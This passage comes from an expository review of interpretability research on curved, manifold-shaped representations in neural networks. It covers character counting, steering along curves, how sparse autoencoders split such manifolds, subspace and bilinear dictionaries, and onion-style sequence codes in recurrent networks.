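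A single boundary head can't distinguish every number of characters left in the line. For example, one head's output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Other heads have different offsets, so their outputs vary most at other distances from the end of the line. Each head's output is almost one-dimensional, but their combined output traces a curve that separates all the counts. Two directions capture 92% of the curve's variance, and changing the model's position on the curve changes its prediction of a newline.

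Near the end of the network, the model combines the number of characters left on the line with the length of the next word. It stores these two numbers in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so the vector for each combination is close to the sum of two parts, one for each number. The word fits if its length is no more than the number of characters left, and a flat boundary separates the combinations that fit from those that don't. On real text, a boundary fitted in three dimensions had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it ranks a randomly chosen place where the line should break above a randomly chosen place where it shouldn't 91% of the time. Some errors occur because the model's prediction of the next word is uncertain.

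So the calculation ends with a simple linear test, even though the quantities leading up to it lie on curves. A probe for whether a newline comes next would succeed at this late stage without revealing how the model had counted characters.

### Ten atoms or one curve

We can describe the count by saying which of the ten atoms are active and how strongly, or by giving a position along one curve. Gurnee and colleagues regard these as two views of the same object, but each leaves something out.

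The list of atoms does not show that they form an ordered family representing one quantity. When described with atoms, a rotation of the curve becomes many separate interactions between count atoms and width atoms. Gurnee and colleagues call this added complexity a "complexity tax". The atoms were also hard to recognise individually. The researchers saw dozens that seemed vaguely related to newlines, and learned what distinguished them only by testing them on text with controlled line widths.

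The curve is simpler, but drawing it requires knowing which variable to average over. Averaging also hides whatever else affects the representation. For example, the researchers found three atoms that respond to counts of about 20 to 45. One is active at every line width, one responds more strongly on long lines, and one responds more strongly near the end of a line. A curve that depends only on the count doesn't show these differences. For the parts of the task that involve meaning, such as choosing the word "aluminum", the researchers had no curve and used only atoms.

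The researchers had begun without a dictionary of atoms, using probes and interventions, and made little progress. They started with probes for a single number, which suited the curved representation badly. More flexible probes would have fixed only that problem. The researchers also hadn't realised that they needed to distinguish the count from the line width, or that the width appears only at newline tokens.

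### Similar curves in other models

The mechanism found in one Claude model also appears in Llama 3.1 70B. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama to write sentences of a set length that end in a given word. They found three heads whose combined output grows as the end approaches. The same heads track the lengths of random character strings, again by aligning a curve for the current position with a curve for the target length.

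To test this, the researchers gave the model two strings of 30 to 50 characters. They took activation vectors from prompts with strings of 10 to 24 characters and inserted them at the punctuation marks that closed the longer strings. The model usually predicted that a third string would end at about the shorter length.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B represents the character count along a helix. Three directions captured 96.8% of the variance among the averages. As the count increases, the curve turns in the plane of two of these directions and rises almost steadily along the third, which keeps its two ends apart.

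### A belief about a distribution

A curve can also represent something that a model infers rather than counts. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. Sarfati and colleagues use "belief" to mean what the model has inferred from its context about the mean and standard deviation, without suggesting that the belief is conscious.

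As the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation held at 100, the activation vectors formed a smooth curve. Varying the standard deviation produced another curve. Linear probes distinguished the means with 87% to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer. But a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 performed progressively worse on pairs of means further along the curve, so no single direction represented the mean along the whole curve.

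The two curves don't combine by addition either. Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict the average vector for a new mean and standard deviation by adding the shift along one curve to the shift along the other, but the predictions didn't match the real averages. If we treat the mean and the standard deviation as separate features, this mismatch violates Olah's criterion of composition as addition. It may be better to treat them as one feature with a two-dimensional surface.

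For the steering experiment, they took activation vectors from the last layer and tried to move the model's belief from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500, keeping the standard deviation at 100. The straight method used the difference between two averages:

s = average(mean 700) − average(mean 300).

Adding half of s should move the mean halfway from 300 to 700. But when the straight path brought the mean of the model's predictions to 500, their spread was much too large. The researchers then moved the vectors along a smooth curve fitted through the average vectors for intermediate means. This shifted the mean to 500 and kept the spread close to 100.

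They also tried steering with the weights of linear probes. Steering along a single straight direction again widened the spread. A curved path based on a whole family of probes did better, but only between means of about 300 and 500. Steering along a curve therefore doesn't always work, and a curve that describes how to read a quantity may not work well for changing it.

The model's predictions also broadened temporarily without steering, when the numbers in a prompt suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700. Straight steering may have produced something like this uncertainty instead of a confident belief in 500. Either way, it changed the spread, which the researchers had meant to leave alone.

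### Straight and curved steering compared

Wurgaft and colleagues compared the same two kinds of path for weekdays, and also tested months, letters and ages. They measured how far the model's output was from a curve fitted to its normal outputs. They defined the distance between two probability distributions p and q as −log Σ √(pq), which is zero when the distributions are identical. The table gives the total distance along each path, averaged over many pairs of start and end points.

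| Concept | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Wurgaft and colleagues found that the straight paths were, on average, 2.8 times as far from normal outputs as the curved ones. Near the middle of some straight paths, the model gave unrelated tokens a higher probability than any of the days, months, letters or ages. These results again come from a layer near the output, so curved steering may not have the same advantage in earlier layers.

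The difference is easy to see in a model of a simple video game. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* presents the example for general readers, and Wurgaft and colleagues give the details. The goal of the game is to get a car out of a valley and up a hill. The model receives an image and an action (accelerate left, accelerate right or do nothing) and predicts the next image. It compresses each image into 64 numbers, and the resulting vectors form a curve ordered by the car's position.

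The researchers moved the vector between two positions in 20 steps. When the vector followed the fitted curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up the hill. Along the straight path, the car became blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place, then jumped to its destination. Some straight paths crossed another part of the curve, and the car appeared at the position that part represents.

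The model's own decoder produced the images, which makes them better evidence than the accompanying probabilities for the car's position. Wurgaft and colleagues calculated those probabilities from distances to points on the activation curve, so a path that followed the curve was bound to do well on that measure.

### When an intervention fails

Many searches for representations inside language models use a steering vector as their causal test. When a representation lies along a curve, that test can fail even if the model has the representation and uses it.

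Suppose we want a vector for "one day later" on the ideal weekday circle. If we subtract Monday's position from Tuesday's and add the result to Friday, the new point is closest in angle to Thursday, at 1.3 times the normal radius, so the vector has moved Friday backwards. The average of the seven steps from each day to the next is exactly zero, because the steps lead all the way round the circle. Steering with that average would have no effect, even though the model stores the days in perfect order.

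Deleting directions can be just as misleading. In Llama 3.1 8B, Todd and colleagues removed the three directions that contained most of the character-count curve, and the average error in placing line breaks rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters at a line width of 150. They then removed three other directions instead, taken from linear probes for the coordinates of an ideal helix. These probes read the same count, but removing their directions had little effect at widths up to 150, likely because the directions for reading a feature differ from those for writing it. Someone who had tried only the probe directions might have concluded that the model doesn't use the curve.

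Copying a representation from one model to another can also fail to reproduce most of an improvement. Todd and colleagues trained a small add-on that pulled the model's representation of character counts towards an ideal helix, without using the correct line breaks as a training target. The average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. But copying only the three helix coordinates from the trained model into the original lowered the error only to 12.9. The training had also changed other directions that mattered. Part of the benefit wasn't specific to these coordinates, since training towards a helix in three random directions lowered the error to 10.6.

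A steering vector's failure is therefore reasonable evidence that a model doesn't represent something along a straight line, but only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it at all. Steering along a curve is a fairer test, but it requires examples labelled with known values, such as dates or character counts, and researchers often lack such labels for the states they most want to find.

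Replacing the whole activation vector with one from another prompt avoids the problem of shape, because the model produced the replacement itself. If even this has no effect, later layers probably don't use the information at that token, though they may still use it at other tokens. In the sentence-writing task, Dunefsky and colleagues could change the length of the sentence by replacing the vector at the token just after the requested number. Replacing it after layer 18 had almost no effect, because attention heads had already passed the information to later tokens.

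## How sparse autoencoders break up curved representations

The weekday circle in GPT-2 and the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku both appeared as families of related atoms, which researchers had to piece together afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues asked whether this is typical, and when a sparse autoencoder represents a curve with a few atoms rather than spreading it over many.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

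They start from a model of activation vectors called an additive mixture of manifolds:

x = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …

Each m is a point on a different manifold, and only a few of the network's manifolds contribute to any one vector. For a text about a hot Tuesday in 1994, the vector might combine one point each from the weekday circle, a curve for years and a curve for temperatures. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the weighted sum of directions in the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues treat the model as a working assumption and don't claim that real networks satisfy it.

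Two numbers describe the size of a manifold. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates that locate a point on it, and the embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. For a circle these are one and two. An autoencoder rebuilds vectors by adding atoms, so the embedding dimension determines how many atoms it needs. There are three possible outcomes:

- **Capture:** a fixed group of atoms, no larger than the embedding dimension, rebuilds every point on the manifold. The same atoms are active everywhere and only their scores change.
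- **Shattering:** each atom covers one patch of the manifold, and atoms for different patches are almost never active together.
- **Dilution:** several atoms are active at every point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. The sets overlap heavily, but no small group accounts for the whole.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that a dictionary can capture a manifold under three conditions. First, the dictionary must contain k atoms that span exactly the k-dimensional flat space around the manifold. Second, the cosine similarity between any two atoms in the dictionary must stay below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a helix. Third, the reconstruction error must be small.

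The proof assumes that an ideal procedure chooses the scores, rather than a trained encoder. This procedure can give an atom a negative score, but an encoder with a ReLU cannot. With non-negative scores, two perpendicular atoms can represent only a quarter of a circle centred on the origin. The second condition also fails for the weekday atoms in GPT-2, which a search could find because neighbouring atoms pointed in similar directions.

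### Why training favours many atoms

Suppose only one atom can be active at a time, and N atoms are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. The error is largest midway between two neighboring atoms, at an angle of π/N from each, where it equals sin(π/N). Keeping the error below 0.1 everywhere takes 32 atoms, and below 0.01 takes 315. Two atoms would reconstruct the circle perfectly if both could be active at once and their coefficients could be positive or negative.

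Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. If a feature fills part of a sphere of radius t in d dimensions, and at most k atoms may be active for it, with k below d, then an error of at most ε requires at least

C · (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

atoms, where C doesn't depend on ε. The bound covers a circle, but not a thin curve winding through six dimensions, such as the character count, because such a curve doesn't fill any part of the sphere.

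An autoencoder may use more atoms than it needs. Many autoencoders are trained with a penalty proportional to the sum of their scores. Rebuilding the point halfway between two perpendicular atoms, at (0.71, 0.71), requires a score of 0.71 on each, for a total of 1.41. An extra atom that points straight at it needs a score of only 1. Adding atoms around the circle therefore lowers the loss, although two directions already span the plane. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports this effect in autoencoders trained on a toy circle, though the gain was slight. The argument doesn't apply to TopK autoencoders, which have no such penalty and keep only the k highest scores for each input.

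### Tests on known shapes and on Llama

To see what training produces, Bhalla and colleagues first built synthetic data from known manifolds. They used eight shapes: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six variants of each and placed the resulting 48 manifolds in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points on four manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 atoms on two million such points, allowing between 3 and 25 active atoms. For each manifold, they picked as many atoms as its embedding dimension and measured how much of the manifold's contribution those atoms reconstructed.

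The sparse autoencoders captured the manifolds best with about four active atoms. A tighter limit split the manifolds across unrelated groups of atoms, and a much looser one diluted them. About four atoms can't have captured everything, though. The manifolds have embedding dimensions from one to four, so spanning four manifolds at once takes ten or eleven atoms on average.

The second test used activation vectors from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of sparse autoencoder on 500 million tokens of text, with 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They then rebuilt the manifolds for concepts such as colours, ages, temperatures and weekdays from a growing number of atoms. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of atoms passed each manifold's dimension, then levelled off. Adding atoms filled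 in the curve piece by piece, like a series of short straight segments. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current autoencoders are in the dilution regime. The published variance curve is an average over manifolds and types of autoencoder, so one type may still have come close to capturing some concept.

For example, most of the autoencoders learned some atoms that respond to the last digit of a year, so that one atom might be active for 1907, 1917, 1927 and so on. Other atoms carry information about the decade. This code needs few atoms, since about ten digit atoms and twenty decade atoms could identify all 199 years in the test with two active at a time. But an atom that responds to every tenth year covers points spread along the whole curve, so it doesn't correspond to a position on a timeline.

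### What an inspection of single atoms misses

If an autoencoder reconstructs activation vectors accurately, its full list of scores preserves their geometry, but the labels for individual atoms leave out much of it.

Someone who labels the atoms one at a time might correctly label one "years ending in 7" and another "the 1990s". But they would miss that these atoms belong to one variable, which values are neighbours, and whether the values form an open line or a closed loop. They would also miss anything that only a combination of scores represents, such as a position between two patches. They could overlook the concept altogether if the atoms that carry it also respond to other things and are labelled only for those.

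Dalili and Mahdavi measured part of this loss in GPT-2. For each of ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries and colours, they picked up to six atoms that best detected the family as a whole. They then trained a classifier to predict from those atoms' scores which member of the family a text mentioned. With the best conventional autoencoder, the classifier was right 68.9% of the time, so atoms that detect the mention of a weekday don't fully identify which one. In Mistral 7B, they selected 77 atoms that responded to the names of months, and the 12 most important supplied only 28% of the total activation.

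This reasoning depends on accurate reconstruction, but the usual measure of accuracy, the share of variance explained, can be misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026) point out in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a few enormous values can put nearly all the variance of a model's activations along one direction. An autoencoder then gets a high score mostly for reconstructing that direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first token of each text nearly eliminates the problem, lowering the direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%.

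Rare concepts pose a similar problem even without such a direction. A rare concept appears in few texts, so its curve adds little to the total variance. An autoencoder could explain 85% of the variance and still leave out the whole curve.

### Grouping atoms by when they are active

If the geometry is spread over many atoms, one can try to find the atoms that belong together. Bhalla and colleagues did this with the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe tiny magnets that point up or down and influence one another. Let sᵢ be +1 if atom i is active on an input and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity the probability

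p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of atoms. The number hᵢ accounts for how often atom i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes the direct link between two atoms, given the state of all the others. If two atoms coincide only because each tends to accompany a third, their coupling is zero.

The signs of the couplings also distinguish the three outcomes. Atoms that capture a manifold are active together, so their couplings are positive. Atoms that shatter it are active on different inputs, so their couplings are negative. Dilution produces couplings of both signs. The method therefore groups atoms with strong couplings of either sign, then keeps the groups whose scores vary mainly along a few directions.

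The clustering that found the weekday circle in GPT-2 relied on cosine similarity instead. That measure can fail because atoms that capture the same manifold may be perpendicular, and atoms on opposite sides of a shattered circle may point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on three atoms each for colours, weekdays and temperatures. Ising couplings separated the three groups cleanly, and cosine similarity did not. However, the test covered only nine atoms, and a simpler measure, how often one atom is active when another is, also separated them cleanly.

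The Ising method, applied without labels to a dictionary of 32,768 atoms, recovered groups for temperature, colour and political leaning. In the method's favour, it also found a manifold that Bhalla and colleagues weren't looking for, which represents the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific passages.

Still, Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of recovery unreliable, "a workaround, not a solution". Many atoms respond to several unrelated things, which blurs the pattern of joint activity. The method is also poorly suited to the dilution they found in Llama. Dilution doesn't produce clear groups, as capture and shattering do.

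### Atoms that change from one training run to the next

Curved representations may also explain why two autoencoders trained on the same data often learn different atoms. If atoms tile a circle, rotating them all by half a tile gives a different set that reconstructs the circle equally well, so which set an autoencoder learns depends on its random initialisation.

Bhalla and colleagues found some support for this when they compared their autoencoders for Llama. The atoms' directions matched only weakly across autoencoders, but the scores agreed closely when the comparison covered only the points on one manifold. These autoencoders also differed in type and size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the random start.

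Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, isolated the effect of the random seed by training 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations with different seeds. They counted two atoms as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. On average, an atom had a match in about 75% of the other runs. Many atoms recurred in nearly every run, but a smaller, unstable group recurred in almost none. Together, the unstable atoms still spanned much the same subspace each time. Most of them responded to rare surface patterns such as fragments of words, and removing them did little harm to the model's predictions.

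Delisle and Tan found the opposite, but only among the most important atoms. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 atoms chosen at random. Across the whole dictionary, more important atoms were still slightly more reproducible, so the two results are compatible.

The reversal occurs because many different sets of atoms can rebuild the one direction with enormous variance, so each run produces a different set. When Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 atoms recurred in the affected models. Tiling a circle creates a similar ambiguity, but here the autoencoder was tiling a straight line, so unstable atoms alone do not indicate curvature.

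Too little training data has a similar effect. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, 2% of the atoms closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference after 5 million tokens, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the same atoms would appear if the autoencoder were trained again.

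### Dictionaries of subspaces

Several research teams have tried to build the geometry into the dictionary. Dalili and Mahdavi replaced single atoms with groups of six directions. The autoencoder chooses groups by the length of their score vectors and places no further penalty on the scores inside a chosen group, so one group can represent a whole circle. In Mistral 7B, a single group represented all twelve months in a ring, in calendar order.

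For each measure, the table compares this method's result in GPT-2 with the best result from three conventional autoencoders. "Absorption" is how much of a concept's representation comes from atoms other than its main ones, so lower is better.

| Measure | Best conventional result | Groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the member of a family | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Absorption for concept families | 46.4% | 23.9% |
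| Model performance preserved by the reconstruction | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The groups keep concepts together better, but they rebuild the activations slightly less well and are harder to describe in a sentence. Mistral also appears to use the subspaces that Dalili and Mahdavi found. When they deleted the month group's subspace from its activations, the probability of a month name in suitable prompts fell from 86.1% to 40.9%. Deleting the weekday group's subspace barely changed that probability.

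Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) developed similar autoencoders, called block-sparse featurizers, in *Structuring Sparsity*. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) gives the example of a colour circle that activates as one atom. On synthetic sums of manifolds, block-sparse featurizers recovered each manifold's contribution with an R² of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for a TopK autoencoder. The comparison somewhat favours block-sparse featurizers because the data follow the same model that inspired their design, and because the score allows only one block or one atom per manifold.

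Most of Fel and colleagues' results on real networks come from image models, where the concepts they found typically had two to four dimensions. The image classifier InceptionV1 has well-known neurons that each detect curves at a particular orientation. Fel and colleagues found that these neurons read from a single continuous manifold of curves. In DINOv3, a more recent image model, they found manifolds for lighting and shadows.

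Older methods for finding manifolds use a dictionary of landmark points instead of directions. Bhalla and colleagues show why landmarks fail when several manifolds are added together. If a text mentions both a weekday and a month, each landmark has to represent a combination of the two, so covering every combination takes 7 × 12 = 84 landmarks, none of which lies on either circle. With directions, 19 detectors are enough, one for each weekday and each month.

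### Bilinear autoencoders

A bilinear autoencoder keeps the directions but squares what it reads along them. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, and Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, train it to rebuild all the products of pairs of entries in x, rather than x itself. In the later version, each unit in the dictionary computes

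z = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …,

where the v's are perpendicular directions and the λ's are weights.

No linear probe can separate points on the weekday circle from points at its centre. But if u and v span the circle's plane, (u·x)² + (v·x)² equals the squared radius for every weekday and zero at the centre. A single unit that computes this sum can therefore detect mentions of a weekday, and its directions identify the plane in which the days lie. Researchers can read these directions from the autoencoder's weights without running any text through it. However, because squaring discards the sign, the unit gives the same output for x and −x.

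In their first study, Dooms and Gauderis found an off-centre circle for the first digits of a year. The later study comes with an online viewer for Qwen 3.5, a more recent language model, in which one unit responds to years and another to words related to the United States. Units that combined several squared readings lowered the reconstruction error in language models. Versions of the autoencoder with different constraints learned different dictionaries but recovered the same subspace of the activations, much as Gerasimov and colleagues found for conventional autoencoders. The units in the opening figure are hand-picked, but Dooms and colleagues also publish random examples. They conclude that multidimensional shapes are very common in language models.

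### How much of the reconstruction error is nonlinear

Some curved structure might also be in the part of the activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this reconstruction error in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map to predict the error from the original activation. The map typically accounted for about half of the error, ranging from 15% to 72%, and they call the rest nonlinear error.

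Wider dictionaries reduced the total error, but in the middle layers the nonlinear part stayed about the same when the number of active atoms was held fixed. The nonlinear part was also harder to break down. A second autoencoder trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part. Both parts harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size. Engels and colleagues conclude that making autoencoders bigger may not be enough.

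The term "nonlinear error" describes only how the error depends on the activation vector, and such error can arise without curved representations. Suppose every feature is a straight direction and the autoencoder can use only 60 atoms at a time. It will drop the weakest features in each text, and no linear map can fully predict which ones those are. Consistent with this explanation, the nonlinear error fell when more atoms could be active. A better procedure for choosing the scores barely reduced it, so the encoder's mistakes are probably not the main cause.

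*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that approximating a curved representation more closely may require more atoms, but that curvature alone doesn't prove some error must always remain. The share of the error that is nonlinear also depends on the training data. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that on Gemma 2 9B, autoencoders trained only on clinical text left less error than general-purpose ones, but that a larger share of it was nonlinear. The size of the nonlinear error is therefore a poor estimate of how much curved structure a search has missed, especially since an autoencoder can reconstruct a curve well and still split it among dozens of atoms.

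## Sequences stored by magnitude in recurrent networks

Every circle and curve discussed so far lies inside a subspace, so a method that keeps the whole subspace loses nothing. Csordás and colleagues found small recurrent networks in which keeping a whole subspace can't isolate a single token, because the networks write all the tokens of a sequence along the same directions and mark each token's position by its magnitude. Any subspace that contains the third token also contains the fourth. The researchers call this an onion representation because a decoder has to peel off the larger tokens to reach the smaller ones.

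### The repeat task

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a single vector, its hidden state, at every step. Csordás and colleagues used a common design called the gated recurrent unit (GRU), with hidden states of 48 to 1,024 numbers, or units. The network reads up to nine tokens, drawn at random from 30 symbols, and then a signal to start repeating them. As it repeats the sequence, each token it produces becomes its next input. It can't reread the original sequence, so the hidden state at the end of the reading phase has to contain all of it.

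After training on a million sequences, the networks with 48 units repeated 95% of new sequences without a mistake, and those with 64 units repeated 97%. The larger networks made almost no errors.

The first hypothesis was that the network stores the token at each position in its own linear subspace. Suppose a network has read "XdYc" in one run and "b4a1" in another. If the hypothesis is right, copying the values in the subspaces for positions one and three from the second run into the first should make the network output "bdac". The experimenters froze the network and trained a search procedure to find subspaces that made these swaps work.

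The second hypothesis was that the subspaces hold pairs of neighbouring tokens. Storing pairs would let a network that has just received "d" look up the pair beginning with "d" and output its second token. Under this hypothesis, changing one token means replacing the two pairs that contain it.

The table shows how often each intervention produced the intended sequence. The last column is for the third hypothesis, the onion.

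| Units | Linear, single tokens | Linear, pairs | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The linear interventions work perfectly in the largest networks and almost never in the smallest. To check whether the search procedure can handle small hidden states, Csordás and colleagues trained other 64-unit networks that receive no feedback while repeating. These networks also solve the task, and the pair intervention succeeded in them 95% of the time, so the procedure can find linear subspaces in a state of this size when they exist.

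### Gates that close together

A GRU updates its hidden state h with the rule

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ uₜ,

where u is new content computed from the current token and the old state, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate z has one value between 0 and 1 for each unit. A value near 1 overwrites the unit, and a value near 0 preserves what it held.

In a network with 1,024 units, the gates shut abruptly, at different times in different units. A unit whose gate shuts just after the third token stores that token, so each position is stored in its own units. In a network with 64 units, all the gates close slowly and together, so each new token enters every unit with a smaller magnitude than the one before.

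This pattern suggested that a token has the same direction wherever it occurs, and that its size gives its position. To test the idea, Csordás and colleagues learned one vector E for each token and a scale for each position j:

sⱼ = g γʲ + β j + b

new state = old state + sⱼ ⊙ (E[new token] − E[old token]).

Each of g, γ, β and b has one learned value per unit. The main term is γʲ, which changes the scale by a constant factor from one position to the next. Fixing γ and β at 1 removed the exponential decay and reduced success at 64 units from 87% to 21%.

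The onion intervention also works 94% of the time in the 1,024-unit networks, although they have a separate subspace for every position. This is probably because their gates also close in order, so a mixture of decay rates across units can approximate the real pattern. The intervention's success alone therefore doesn't show that a network uses an onion code. The argument that the small networks use one depends on the failure of both linear interventions in those networks and on how their gates behave.

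### A worked example with two tokens

For example, a network could represent two symbols, a and b, as perpendicular vectors of length one. It would multiply the first token's vector by 1 and the second's by 0.1, then add them.

| Sequence | Amount of a | Amount of b |
|---|---|---|
| bb | 0 | 1.1 |
| ba | 0.1 | 1 |
| ab | 1 | 0.1 |
| aa | 1.1 | 0 |

The two amounts always add up to 1.1, so the four states lie on a straight line, in the order shown. In that order, the first token is b, b, a, a, and a threshold at 0.5 separates the two values without error. The second token is b, a, b, a, so no threshold classifies more than three of the four states correctly, and the best linear estimate accounts for only 1% of the second token's variation. With three symbols, the nine possible states would form three small triangles at the corners of a large one.

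A decoder that peels off each token after outputting it avoids this problem. Given the state for "ab", it outputs a, the larger component. It then subtracts one unit of a, which leaves 0.1 of b, and outputs b. For "aa", the subtraction leaves 0.1 of a, so it outputs a again. In the trained networks, each output token is fed back and determines what the network subtracts.

Longer sequences work too, provided that each token's scale is larger than the sum of all later scales. If each scale is γ times the one before, the later scales add up to less than γ/(1 − γ) times the current one, and this factor is below 1 whenever γ is below one half. Csordás and colleagues built a toy network on this principle with γ = 0.4, and it repeated every validation sequence correctly in all five training runs. Its ninth token has a scale of 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007.

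Although a linear probe can't read the second token, adding a vector can still change it. The average state for sequences ending in a, minus the average for those ending in b, is 0.1 times the vector for a minus 0.1 times the vector for b. Adding this difference turns "ab" into "aa" and "bb" into "ba". This example therefore meets Chris Olah's first criterion, composition as addition, but not his second, intensity as scaling, because multiplying the vector for "the second token is a" by ten gives the vector for "the first token is a".

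The effect of a steering vector therefore depends on its length. If we rescale the same difference to length one and add it to "bb", the state contains 0.71 of a and 0.39 of b. Peeling now returns "ab", so the intervention has changed the first token but not the second. A researcher who tried only vectors of a standard length could conclude that the second token has no steering vector.

A sparse autoencoder with one atom for a and one for b could reconstruct all four states perfectly, but the order of the tokens would appear only in the sizes of the two scores. Someone labelling the atom for a would probably write "the sequence contains a" and miss its position. Tokens stored at small scales also contribute very little variance. If there are nine scales, each 0.4 times the previous one, and the token vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the first three tokens account for 99.6% of the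 variance, so an autoencoder could explain that much while losing the other six.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, propose an autoencoder that is closer to peeling. It picks the atom that best matches the activation vector, subtracts that atom's contribution and searches what is left. They mention onion codes as a motivation, but they mainly tested the method on artificial hierarchies of concepts and models that process images. For the state "ab", this method would find a and then b. For "aa", it would remove all 1.1 units of a in one step, so the repetition would show only in the size of the score.

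### Probes that read the whole sequence at once

Csordás and colleagues also trained several probes to recover the sequence from the final hidden state of the 64-unit networks. One was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that can learn nonlinear relationships.

| Probe | How it decodes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | All tokens at once | 1% |
| MLP | All tokens at once | 4% |
| New GRU without feedback | One token at a time | 25% |
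| New GRU with feedback | One token at a time | 98% |
| Onion probe | One token at a time, by peeling | 97% |

The onion probe uses a small nonlinear classifier to identify the token with the largest magnitude, subtracts that token's learned vector, scaled for its position, and repeats. The original network can decode the state, so the information was available to every probe. A large enough MLP could in principle compute the same answer, but the one in the experiment didn't learn to.

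Replacing a linear probe with a more flexible one therefore won't always work. The probes that succeeded could use each decoded token to make the next one easier to decode, and the onion probe was built around a specific guess about the code. More flexible probes also carry the opposite risk of computing something the network itself never computed.

A successful probe doesn't show which code the network uses. In the 64-unit networks trained without feedback, the onion probe recovered 96% of sequences and a linear probe recovered 89%.

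Csordás and colleagues point to a shortage of space to explain why the onion code appears. A linear code needs a direction for each symbol at each position, or 30 × 9 = 270 directions, while an onion code needs only 30. But the 64-unit networks without feedback used a linear code and repeated the sequences perfectly, so a shortage of space can't be the whole explanation at that size. Feedback seems to matter as much, since it makes a compact code easy to decode.

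These results come from small networks and an artificial task. An onion code suits a network that recalls a list in order or in reverse, because the network has to remove four tokens before it can read the fifth. It would suit a language model poorly if the model needed a particular earlier word at an unpredictable moment. Csordás and colleagues argue that large language models also have to fit very many features into relatively few dimensions, which might favour similar codes. They didn't test this in a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models.

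### From random tokens to spoken words

In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) tested the onion account on a more natural task. They trained a 128-unit LSTM, another gated recurrent network, to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words, given as sequences of phonemes (the individual sounds of speech). The network also repeats 97% of made-up words that follow English sound patterns.

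To isolate each phoneme's contribution, Momeni and colleagues subtracted the network's state before the phoneme from its state afterwards. The contributions got smaller along the word, as the onion account predicts. This decline came from training, since networks with random weights did not show it. However, a phoneme's contributions pointed in similar directions only at neighbouring positions and were almost perpendicular at distant ones, which contradicts the onion account's prediction that a phoneme keeps the same direction at every position.

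Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a spiral code, in which the position factor both shrinks and turns:

φ(p) = R(p) s(p).

For each position p, s(p) is a vector of decaying scales. R(p) groups the entries of that vector into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to p, at a rate learned for that pair. As in the onion intervention, the experimenters multiplied the difference between two phonemes' vectors by the result and added the product to the state. They then checked whether the network pronounced the intended word.

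| Intervention | Real word to made-up word | Made-up word to real word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, one position | 0% | 10% |
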